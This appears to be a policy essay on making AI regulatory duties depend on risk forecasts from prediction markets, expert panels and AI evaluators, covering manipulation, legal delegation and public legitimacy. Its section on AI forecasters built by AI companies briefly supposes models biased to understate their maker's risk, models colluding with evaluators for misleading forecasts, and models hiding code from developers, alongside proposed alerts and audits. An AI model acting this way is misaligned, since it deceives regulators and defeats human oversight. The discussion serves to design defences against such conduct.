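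Deck and colleagues therefore designed their experiment to favor the manipulator. Eight ordinary traders each received a clue, correct two times in three, about whether a contract would pay 100 or nothing. The manipulator knew the answer and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulator earned nothing from trading and was paid according to how much a group of forecasters invested in the wrong outcome. The forecasters could watch the market but not trade in it.

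Without a manipulator, average prices correlated at 0.69 with the best estimate from all the clues combined, or at 0.59 when the traders had more money. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, so the price was worthless as a forecast. Offers that nobody had yet accepted still contained useful information, which a regulator could monitor. Each condition had only one session, and a manipulator with a third of the money is an extreme case. But an AI company might well have that share of the money in a thin market about itself, and it would also know more than the other traders.

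Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested small price distortions in 817 real markets on Manifold, a platform where users trade in its own currency. Many of the questions were about AI. They raised the price by five percentage points in some markets, lowered it by five in others, and left the rest alone. They skipped markets where moving the price that far would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, worth $2 as a charity donation.

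The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. If a regulator's market behaved the same way, one bet that lowered the price from 12 to 7 percent would leave it at about 9.2 percent two months later, still below the cutoff. Rasooly and Rozzi argue that traders partly learn from the price itself, so a small and plausible change persuades them. In a follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, they spent an average of $15.72 to move each price by four points, and the effect was still visible days later.

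Most of these markets were small. When Rasooly and Rozzi split them at the median number of traders, prices recovered 33 percent of the way within a week in the busier half and 17 percent in the quieter half. A market that could stop a leading AI company would attract far more attention than these did. But a large market isn't guaranteed to resist manipulation, as traders found during the 2012 US presidential election.

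*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade in the election market on Intrade, where people had bet more than $230 million. One trader placed about a quarter of all the money on Mitt Romney and lost almost $6.9 million. On election night, this trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes on orders that held Barack Obama's price near 70 percent while it rose on the rival exchange Betfair. When the trader stopped at about 9 p.m., Intrade's price jumped to Betfair's.

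The trader may have wanted to encourage Romney's donors and voters, though Rothschild and Sethi cannot rule out a sincere belief that Romney would win. Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, but Americans found that exchange harder to use. For months, Obama's price was 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair. Observers could see the gap, but buying in one market and selling in the other was too expensive and awkward to close it. A regulator might similarly see that a price looks wrong but be unable to correct it or prove why.

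If officials consulted a forecast but were not bound by it, a company could weaken the forecast's influence without manipulating it, by spreading doubts about who was trading. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, found that people who suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and made worse decisions, even when nobody had manipulated the prices. An automatic trigger would not have this weakness, but it would respond to a manipulated price as readily as to any other.

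### Insiders and the source that settles the bet

Some traders have profited by changing the evidence that settles a contract. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, which the platform Polymarket settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid the traders who had bet on a capture, and the supposed advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said it had not approved the change, and it dismissed an employee.

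Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a vote when they expected few people to take part. Polymarket's staff recommended "no" two minutes before the vote closed, then switched when they saw that "yes" was winning. The final vote was 99 percent "yes", although the apparent agreement had fallen apart.

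An AI company could influence an outcome more directly. If a contract depended on whether its next model would pass a hacking test by March, the company could delay the model until April. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* recommends using outcomes too large for one trader to move, such as national employment in an occupation. Few outcomes that matter for AI safety are that large. The outcome of a contract on a disaster is harder to influence, but someone still has to decide whether an AI model was a cause.

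Insider trading is a different problem, because it can make a price more accurate. Astral Codex Ten argues that it harms other traders but helps people who want information. If an engineer knows that a safeguard has failed and bets on a security breach, the regulator gets an early warning. Abaluck suggests that AI companies could run internal markets and give employees money that they would have to trade with. But employees who own shares might care more about avoiding a pause than about making money in the market. If a pause would cut the value of an employee's $5 million holding by a tenth, the employee would lose $500,000, so a $10,000 trading profit would be a weak reason to reveal bad news.

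Recent cases suggest that insiders trade on confidential information. Shortly before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, someone bet about $32,000 that it would happen. Prosecutors have since charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on such contracts (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In October, Kalshi was examining several small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (Scripps News, 2026, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*). The law is still unsettled, and the soldier's case involves a dispute over whether the contracts are swaps, a type of financial contract that federal law regulates (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*).

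Astral Codex Ten replies that the press exaggerates such stories, since Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi close to five thousand. That is a fair defence of prediction markets in general, but a regulator would depend on a few markets with unusually high stakes, which are the most worth manipulating.

Risk assessors could also trade on what they learn. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over bets on companies the firm audited (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). An AI assessor with a similar bet would have a personal reason to raise or lower the official estimate. Lawmakers could ban assessors, officials and company employees from trading, but the market would lose the people who know most about the risk.

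### Pressure on assessors

Choosing the assessors may be the easiest way to influence their estimate, because nobody has to lie. When forecasters disagree as widely as they did about the risk of an outbreak, whoever appoints the panel can largely decide the result. A regulator could prevent this by drawing names at random from a pool of qualified people. But if half the pool's estimates were above the cutoff and half below, the company's duties would depend on chance.

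Assessors also face a conflict of interest if the companies they assess hire them, because an assessor who reports a high risk may lose the next contract. A regulator could instead charge every company a fee and assign the assessors itself. Companies could still offer assessors jobs later, so lawmakers might require a waiting period before they can accept. That would make assessors harder to recruit, because the field is small and most people with experience work at the companies.

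Assessors may also exaggerate because they want or fear regulation, and ordinary rewards for accuracy barely discourage this. Suppose the regulator pays an assessor $100,000 minus $100,000 times the Brier score. An assessor who believes the risk is 0.5 percent but reports 1 percent, to get over a 0.8 percent cutoff, loses on average:

$100,000 × (0.01 − 0.005)² = $2.50

An assessor who understates a 1 percent risk as 0.5 percent also loses $2.50. These payments work better when the probabilities are less extreme. An assessor who reported 60 percent instead of an honest 30 percent would lose $9,000. A regulator can therefore pay assessors to be honest about next month's hacking test much more easily than about a catastrophe.

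The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to conclude that their models are safe. It thinks an institution that can resist this pressure would be difficult to build, and warns that a poorly built one could crowd out rules that are harder to game. Much of the pressure would look like ordinary scientific argument. A company's researchers know its models best, and can always offer another reason why an alarming result does not count. Assessors should listen, since the researchers will sometimes be right, but assessors will rarely hear equally detailed arguments for the other side.

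Assessors also depend on the company for evidence. Even with an employee's access, they will not have time to read everything, and staff can steer them to reassuring experiments. Publishing the reasons for each estimate would help outsiders notice what is missing, unless the company can redact the relevant evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

### AI forecasters built by the companies they judge

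AI evaluators don't need fees or future jobs, but AI companies make the best models to build them on. A company could train its model to slightly underestimate the risks of its own plans, or overestimate the risks of a rival's. If this halved an unbiased forecast of 1.2 percent, the company would fall below a 0.8 percent cutoff, and years without a disaster would not reveal the bias. The bias could also be accidental, because a model trained on a company's own safety arguments might give them more weight than an outsider would.

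Abaluck's plan to hide which models are evaluating a company would give limited protection, because there are few leading developers. If a regulator used three of the five best models, each developer would know that its own had a 60 percent chance of being chosen. A regulator could check for bias by giving each evaluator the same records under different company names, although a model might recognize its maker's code without the name.

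Abaluck wants any detected communication between a company's models and the evaluators to set off an alert and a harsh response from the regulator, in case the models offer the evaluators something in return for a misleading forecast. These safeguards are still proposals, and a regulator would have to test them by planting messages and checking whether they set off alerts.

Hiding records may be easier than biasing an evaluator. Abaluck wants regular audits to check that evaluators receive complete information, and penalties for deliberate concealment that include criminal charges. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from hiding code without their developers' knowledge, so evaluators should allow for that possibility in their forecasts. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records, because unexplained gaps would raise the forecast.

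Abaluck's plan could still allow market manipulation, because he wants evaluators to use prices from public prediction markets as one of their inputs. These prices may improve the evaluators' forecasts, but anyone who distorted a thinly traded market might shift all their forecasts at once. A regulator could have each evaluator make one forecast with market prices and one without, and investigate any large difference.

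### How long the defences take

If each trader's position is limited, manipulating the price takes more people. With a limit of 5,000 contracts in the earlier market, moving the price from 12 to 8 percent would take nine people instead of one. But the limit also restricts honest traders. An employee who knew that the risk was really 30 percent could raise the price from 8 percent to only 8.4 percent. It would take five people with the same information to reach the 10 percent cutoff. The limit should apply to contracts, not dollars, because a dollar limit would restrict people lowering the price far more than people raising it. The platform would also have to check traders' identities, or one person could open nine accounts.

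Averaging prices over time works well against brief distortions. The 90 minutes of trading on Intrade would have moved a seven-day average by less than a hundredth of the distortion. Small, persistent distortions are harder to remove. In Rasooly and Rozzi's markets, more than two thirds of the gap would have remained in a 30-day average. Averaging also delays the response to real news. If an honest forecast jumped from 2 to 20 percent overnight, a seven-day average would reach a 10 percent cutoff on the fourth day, and a 30-day average on the 14th.

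Using several sources makes a false price easier to notice. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets whose questions also appeared on Metaculus reversed 47 percent of the distortion in a week, compared with 23 percent for the others, although the evidence for this difference was weak. The rule for combining sources also affects who can manipulate the trigger. Suppose a regulator uses forecasts from a market, a panel and AI evaluators. If any one of them can trigger a pause, a company trying to avoid it has to hold down all three forecasts, while a rival trying to cause it has to raise only one. If two must agree, each side has to move two, but the pause may have to wait for the slower source, which could add up to a month if a panel meets monthly.

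A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest estimates, limits the influence of one dishonest assessor. Suppose five assessors honestly put a risk at 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 percent, and the cutoff for a pause is 0.8 percent. If the assessor at 0.3 percent wants a pause and says 10 percent instead, the ordinary mean rises from 0.6 to 2.5 percent, but the trimmed mean rises only to 0.73 percent. If the assessor at 0.5 percent also says 10 percent, the trimmed mean rises to 3.9 percent. Trimming also limits the influence of a lone assessor whose high estimate is honest and right, in which case the regulator would have to wait while the others examined the evidence.

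Audits need more time to catch small omissions. Suppose a cloud provider lists 1,000 experiments and the company has withheld five of them from the evaluators. Checking 100 at random would give a 41 percent chance of finding at least one, and checking about 450 would give a 95 percent chance. At 50 checks a day, the larger audit would take nine days instead of two. If hiding the experiments saved the company $50 million, the smaller audit would deter it only if the penalty were above about $122 million. Forecasts can continue during an audit, so the delay matters mainly when the regulator wants a complete record before ending a pause.

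A regulator could use stronger defences against manipulation for more expensive duties. A high reading from any one source could start monthly reports at once, while a pause could require two sources to agree and a seven-day average above the cutoff. A company would have more to gain from manipulating the forecast to avoid a pause than to avoid monthly reports, but it would also have to deceive more people for longer. If a model could do serious harm within that week, the regulator would also need a way to act immediately on a measured warning sign.

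## Would forecast-based duties be lawful, clear and legitimate?

Even if nobody manipulates a forecast, a company that has to stop work because of it will probably sue. It might argue that it could not have known its duties when it made its plans, or that lawmakers may not hand such a decision to a panel or a market. Careful drafting can answer much of this, mainly by giving an official the final say. The public may object instead that forecasters can't tell anyone how much risk to accept.

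### What a company can know before it starts

A rule provides legal certainty if people can work out their duties in advance. Suppose a company plans a training run that will use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, spread evenly over 2027.

With a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the company knows in January that it will cross the line around the end of June. It may be less sure which compute counts toward the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run, while the EU also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data. A company planning 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of other work would cross the threshold only if the other work counted. Lawmakers can settle this by defining what counts as training compute.

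A capability trigger makes the date less certain. If the company's models can now handle three-hour hacking tasks and that length doubles every seven months, they will reach METR's eight-hour tier in late October. If it doubles every five months, they will reach the tier in early August, and if it doubles every ten months, they won't reach it until 2028. The company can't know which rate will hold, but it can run the test itself every few weeks and leave hacking material out of the training data.

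Now suppose the trigger is a panel's forecast of a particular disaster by the end of 2027. The cutoff is 0.8 percent, and in January the forecast is 0.4 percent. Good forecasters have no reason to expect their forecast to rise or fall on average, because they would already have allowed for any change they expected. If the forecast will either climb to 0.8 percent or fade to zero, and q is the chance that it climbs, then:

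0.8q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0.4, so q = 0.5

The company therefore faces up to a 50 percent chance that the duty will apply at some point in the year. The chance is lower if the forecast might jump well past the cutoff. To be 95 percent sure of avoiding the duty whatever the pattern of news, the company would need a January forecast of 0.04 percent or less, a twentieth of the cutoff. These figures assume excellent forecasters, and forecasters who overreact to news would make the duty even harder to predict. Much of that news will be about other companies' models.

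### Notice, bands and protection for work under way

Lawmakers could reduce this uncertainty in several ways. Suppose the duty is to have outside auditors approve each new stage of training. The monthly forecasts are 0.4 percent in January, 0.5 in February, 0.9 in March, 0.7 in April, 0.9 in May, 0.6 in June, 0.8 in July, 0.5 in August, and 0.3 from September to December.

| Rule | When the duty applies in 2027 | Times it starts or stops |
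|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.8 percent | March, May and July | 6 |
| Band: starts at 0.8 percent, ends below 0.4 | March to August | 2 |
| The same band with two months' notice | May to August | 2 |
| Protection for training runs already under way | Never | 0 |

With the band, the company doesn't have to hire and dismiss auditors every few weeks. But it also undergoes three more months of audits while the forecast is below the cutoff, when the break-even formula suggests that audits aren't worth the cost.

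A notice period gives the company time to prepare, but it also means the company has no auditors in March and April, when the forecast has already peaked. How much notice is right depends on the duty. A company can start monthly reports almost at once, but if it needs four months to secure its computers, requiring that immediately would in effect force it to pause. A regulator could also shorten the notice when the forecast is far above the cutoff.

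Protecting work already under way gives the company nearly complete certainty, but it removes most of the reason for using a forecast, which is to respond to news. It also rewards companies for starting early, or for describing every later experiment as part of the same run. A narrower version would divide the run into three-month stages and protect only the current one. The duty triggered by the March forecast would then start in April, and the regulator would never wait more than three months.

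Bands and notice periods change when a duty starts and stops, but they do little to help a company predict whether the duty will ever start. A regulator could at least ask the panel to publish each forecast with the chance that it will pass the cutoff within six months.

A published forecast might matter in court even if the law used forecasts only as advice. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that American judges could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, which affects whether a company was negligent. A forecast that gave a specific disaster a 2 percent chance would be more direct evidence of foreseeability, so publishing one could change a company's legal position in the middle of a training run.

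### What EU law lets forecasters decide

*Article 290* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) lets EU legislators authorize the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. The essential elements must stay in the law itself, which must also define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power. The Commission's power to update the compute threshold is delegated in this way. *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers* (Chamon, 2021) treats the requirement that a delegation be specific as separate from the ban on delegating essential elements, so legislators must satisfy both.

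How much risk Europeans should bear is a political choice, so it probably counts as essential, as do which harms matter and which duties follow. The Commission could then update the wording of a question or the list of forecasters. The rule for combining forecasts may also be essential, because in the earlier example with five forecasters, replacing the mean with the median would have about the same effect as changing the cutoff fourfold.

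Deciding that a company has passed the cutoff applies the law rather than amending it. EU law also limits who may make such decisions. In Meroni (1958), the Court of Justice ruled against an arrangement under which private bodies helped run a levy on scrap metal. According to Mondaq (2014), the court distinguished clearly defined executive powers, which a court can check against objective criteria, from powers that involve "a wide margin of discretion".

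Britain relied on Meroni when it challenged the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope that the price will fall. According to Solicitors Journal's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA could restrict the practice when national authorities had not dealt with a threat to orderly markets or financial stability. Deciding that such a threat exists involves a forecast, although it doesn't have to be numerical.

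The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power in January 2014 because various conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion (*Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council*, 2014). Repasi's *Assessment of the Judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2014) quotes the central finding that the powers were "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review".

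A forecast by an EU regulator would therefore be the easiest to defend, especially if it came from the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. A private panel that could impose duties by itself would be harder to defend, because ESMA is a public body. Legislators could fix the panel's question, evidence and method, but its members' answers might still differ by a factor of 200, as forecasts of a disease outbreak did, and that looks like a wide margin of discretion. The AI Act's scientific panel avoids this problem because it only alerts the Commission.

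A binding market price would be even harder to justify, because no identifiable body would hold the power and nobody could require the traders to follow the law's criteria. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) quotes the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, on the fear that agencies could become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power". An agency at least has a director and a budget that politicians can control, which a market does not.

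### What American law lets forecasters decide

American law has long allowed duties that start when an official makes a finding. In Field v. Clark (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president reinstate tariffs on goods such as sugar and coffee after finding that the exporting country taxed American products unfairly. In J. W. Hampton (1928), it upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs, which officials had to estimate. The Court asked only whether Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" to guide the decision.

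The Court has struck down only two statutes for failing this test, both in 1935. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article from the Cato Institute, points out that nothing in the later cases prevents the Court from striking down another. Still, a law that named the harm, the cutoff and the duty would give an agency far more guidance than many laws the Court has upheld.

The closest precedent for an outside forecast is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). American telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate:

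Rate = projected spending by the fund / projected revenue of the companies

A private nonprofit projects the spending and adds up the companies' own revenue forecasts, and these figures feed directly into a compulsory charge on the companies. For the first quarter of 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent, so a company expecting $10 million in revenue subject to the charge owed $2.52 million.

The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power because the law set no maximum rate. The Court disagreed, six to three, because Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the program and had specified whom it should serve and what kinds of service it could fund. The majority noted that a numerical limit could be so high that it left an agency with boundless power. It also accepted that the services could evolve, since a law promising every home a landline would soon have been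 obsolete.

Congress could therefore probably tell an agency to prevent "unacceptable" AI risks without choosing a figure, if it listed the relevant harms and the factors to weigh. Such a law would satisfy the constitutional test, but a company planning a year-long training run would learn very little from it. Forecast-based duties need to be clear as well as lawfully delegated.

The challengers also argued that the FCC had handed its power to the private nonprofit. In Carter Coal (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry, because their interests could conflict with those of the companies they regulated. Four years later, in Sunshine Anthracite, it approved a law under which coal companies proposed prices and an agency accepted, rejected or changed them. In the FCC case, the Court treated the arrangement like the one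 in Sunshine Anthracite because the FCC appoints the nonprofit's board, approves its budget, and reviews its projections before setting the rate.

The challengers replied that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. The Court held that it doesn't matter how often an agency overrules a private adviser, as long as the advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval. An AI regulator that accepted every forecast from its panel would pass this test, though critics could reasonably say the panel was in charge.

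The ruling gives less support to a duty that starts after 30 days unless an official objects. Under the FCC's rules, the rate is "deemed approved" after 14 days, but by then the FCC has reviewed the projections and published the rate itself. An AI law would be legally safer if it required an official to adopt the forecast and then allowed 30 days for changes.

The nonprofit, however, estimates the cost of programs that FCC rules define closely, and its errors become visible within months. Assessors of catastrophic risk have to use far more judgment, so a court might examine more closely whether they were setting policy.

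A market whose price automatically started a pause would be closer to Carter Coal, because a company's rivals could trade to stop its work. Defenders could point out that federal law already ties the interest rate on new student loans to the yield at a Treasury auction. But investors in that auction are buying government debt and have no reason to care about student loans, while traders in an AI market would know that their trades could stop a company.

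| Source of the forecast | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator | Probably lawful if the law limits its discretion | Probably lawful if Congress gives clear guidance |
| An outside panel | Safe as advice, doubtful as a binding decision | Probably lawful if the agency has to approve it |
| A market price | Usable as evidence, very doubtful as an automatic trigger | Usable as evidence, doubtful as an automatic trigger |

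Congress might want to protect the forecasters from political pressure by putting them in an independent agency, but this could be unconstitutional. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in the FCC case, wrote separately that giving such powers to independent agencies raises substantial constitutional questions because the president cannot fully control them. The Court had already struck down a law that gave an official two layers of protection from dismissal. Congress cannot supervise the forecasters itself either, because Bowsher v. Synar (1986) held that an official whom Congress could remove could not dictate automatic budget cuts.

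### What a court could examine

A company that disputes whether it crossed a compute threshold can ask a judge to have the operations recounted, and one that disputes a test result can ask for another test. If a company disputed a forecast, the judge would have to review the reasons behind it, and some forecasts are given without reasons.

A market price comes with no stated reasons. A court could check whether the contract matched the harm named in the law, whether enough people traded, and whether anyone manipulated the price. But it couldn't determine why the price was 0.9 percent instead of 0.7, because thousands of trades produced it and traders don't have to explain their trades.

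A panel can publish each member's reasons, but they may not explain the average. Suppose two assessors estimate the chance that somebody steals a model and the chance that the theft then leads to disaster:

| | Theft | Disaster after theft | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 40 percent | 1 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Second assessor | 1 percent | 40 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Average | 20.5 percent | 20.5 percent | 0.4 percent |

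Both assessors put the overall risk at 0.4 percent, half the 0.8 percent cutoff. But a judge who multiplied the panel's average answers to the two questions would get 4.2 percent, more than five times the cutoff. The assessors agree on the conclusion but reject each other's reasons for it, so the panel has no single explanation to defend.

Removing one member's estimate can also decide whether a duty applies. The earlier estimates of 0.4, 0.9 and 2.4 percent have a mean of 1.23 percent, which is above the 1 percent cap. If the company persuaded a court to throw out the highest estimate because the assessor had a conflict of interest, the mean would fall to 0.65 percent and the duty would end. A law could require the regulator to replace a disqualified assessor before recalculating.

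Abaluck's AI evaluators would give their explanation only to the regulator, under seal, and a company can hardly answer evidence it isn't allowed to see. A judge could read the explanation in private, or let the company's lawyers read it if they agree to keep it secret. Even then, an AI model's explanation may not describe what produced its number.

A court can more easily review an agency's decision if the agency treats the forecast as one piece of evidence. The agency can explain why it trusted the panel, how it dealt with contrary evidence and why the duty was worth the burden, and the court can ask whether a reasonable official could have reached that conclusion. But if a pause lasts six weeks and the case takes six months, a company that wins will already have lost money from the pause. Lawmakers could provide for a hearing within days on simple questions, such as whether the regulator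 used the right forecasters and formula, and leave the harder arguments for later.

### How likely is harm, and how much is acceptable?

Suppose all forecasters agree that a new model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and that a pause would halve the risk. On average, the pause would save 250 lives. Suppose they also agree that the pause would delay medical research, and that 300 people would die as a result.

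Someone who only counts expected deaths would let the company carry on. Someone else might require the pause because they think many deaths in one disaster are worse than the same number of scattered deaths, or because they think a company has no right to impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it. These people all accept the same forecasts, so a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement.

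Some value choices are harder to see because they are part of the forecast question. A regulator who asks only about disasters that kill at least a million people has decided that an attack killing 900,000 should not trigger the duty. A one-year deadline gives less weight to slow dangers than a ten-year deadline does.

Company executives currently make many of these choices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the world should "accept some bad things happening" to gain the benefits of AI and leave people free to use it. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that nobody elected Altman to decide this, and cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 percent of Americans favored pausing AI development and data center construction until safeguards are in place. The poll is evidence of what people want, but it doesn't establish how many would still want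 a pause after hearing its downsides.

Expert forecasts have advantages for the factual question. Outsiders can score them, forecasters can change them without a vote in parliament, and lobbyists who dislike them have to argue about evidence. These advantages shrink for catastrophes, where nobody can score the forecasts in time. Even an excellent forecasting record doesn't give an expert special authority to decide how much danger other people should live with.

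### A citizens' assembly

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that companies should slow the pace of AI development. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such agreement is not enough, because each company and country fears that the others will race ahead.

They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. For example, if a joint slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 4, and holding back alone is worth nothing, the company should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that all its rivals will too. Raising companies' confidence that their rivals will hold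 back could be enough to end the race without a world government.

Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that every side trusts. Outside evaluators with access to the companies can do some of the verifying. But if the companies engage the evaluators and define the risk limits, the results can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The same objection applies to the AI Futures Project's cap, since Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a risk estimate from assessors certified by the US government. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

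Such assemblies usually consist of about 100 to 150 ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts and deliberate over several weekends. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that they are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. They would also be too slow to act in an emergency, but they could set limits in advance on what officials may do in one.

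This division fits a forecast-based trigger well. An assembly might recommend that AI add no more than a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people, and that officials be allowed to pause a model for up to 90 days when the forecast is higher. Forecasters would estimate the risk, and officials would act within those limits. A year later, the assembly could examine how the officials had used their power.

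An assembly would not remove all the arbitrariness. If 52 percent of the public would accept some level of risk, a random group of 150 people has roughly a 30 percent chance of lacking a majority for it before deliberation begins. If 60 percent would accept it, the chance is below 1 percent. So an assembly is more reliable for finding limits that a clear majority supports than for choosing between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Its members will also depend on whoever selects the experts they hear.

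Another difficulty is that a full global assembly may take too long, as Landemore concedes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would start with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which could produce a draft within months, and then hold online discussions among people, followed by national and global assemblies. She admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because chatbot users may not represent humanity and AI models tend to reflect a narrower range of values than people hold. The draft would also depend on the companies whose work it was meant to guide.

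Landemore does not expect the result to bind anyone in court, and compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades. A trigger for regulatory duties, however, must be legally binding. In the EU, legislators would have to enact the assembly's limit themselves if it is an essential element of the law. The US Congress could also enact it, or require an agency to consider it. Elected politicians would still be responsible for the number, but if they departed from the assembly's advice, they would have to explain why publicly.

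### Selective enforcement

A government could also use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project admits that its risk cap is more vulnerable to this than limits on computation, which would apply equally to every leading company. This is a realistic danger in the United States. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the government's AI testing center is inside the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss.

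A hostile government would not need to bias any estimate. Suppose all companies are equally safe, and each assessment has a 10 percent chance of putting a company over the cap by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in a year is:

Assessed every quarter: 1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 percent

Assessed every month: 1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 72 percent

Officials could assess a disfavored company more often and say they were being careful. A law could prevent this by requiring the same schedule, assessors and weights for every company, and a court could easily check whether officials had followed the law.

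Compute thresholds also leave some room for abuse. Legislators can set the cutoff just below one company's planned model, and officials can ignore a violation by a company they favor. But a judge can at least see when two companies have used the same amount of computation and only one faces a penalty.

A government could avoid singling out any company by using one forecast for the whole industry and imposing the same duty on every leading company when the forecast passed the cutoff. That would be fairer in one respect, but a company that had spent heavily on safeguards would have to pause along with its most reckless competitor.
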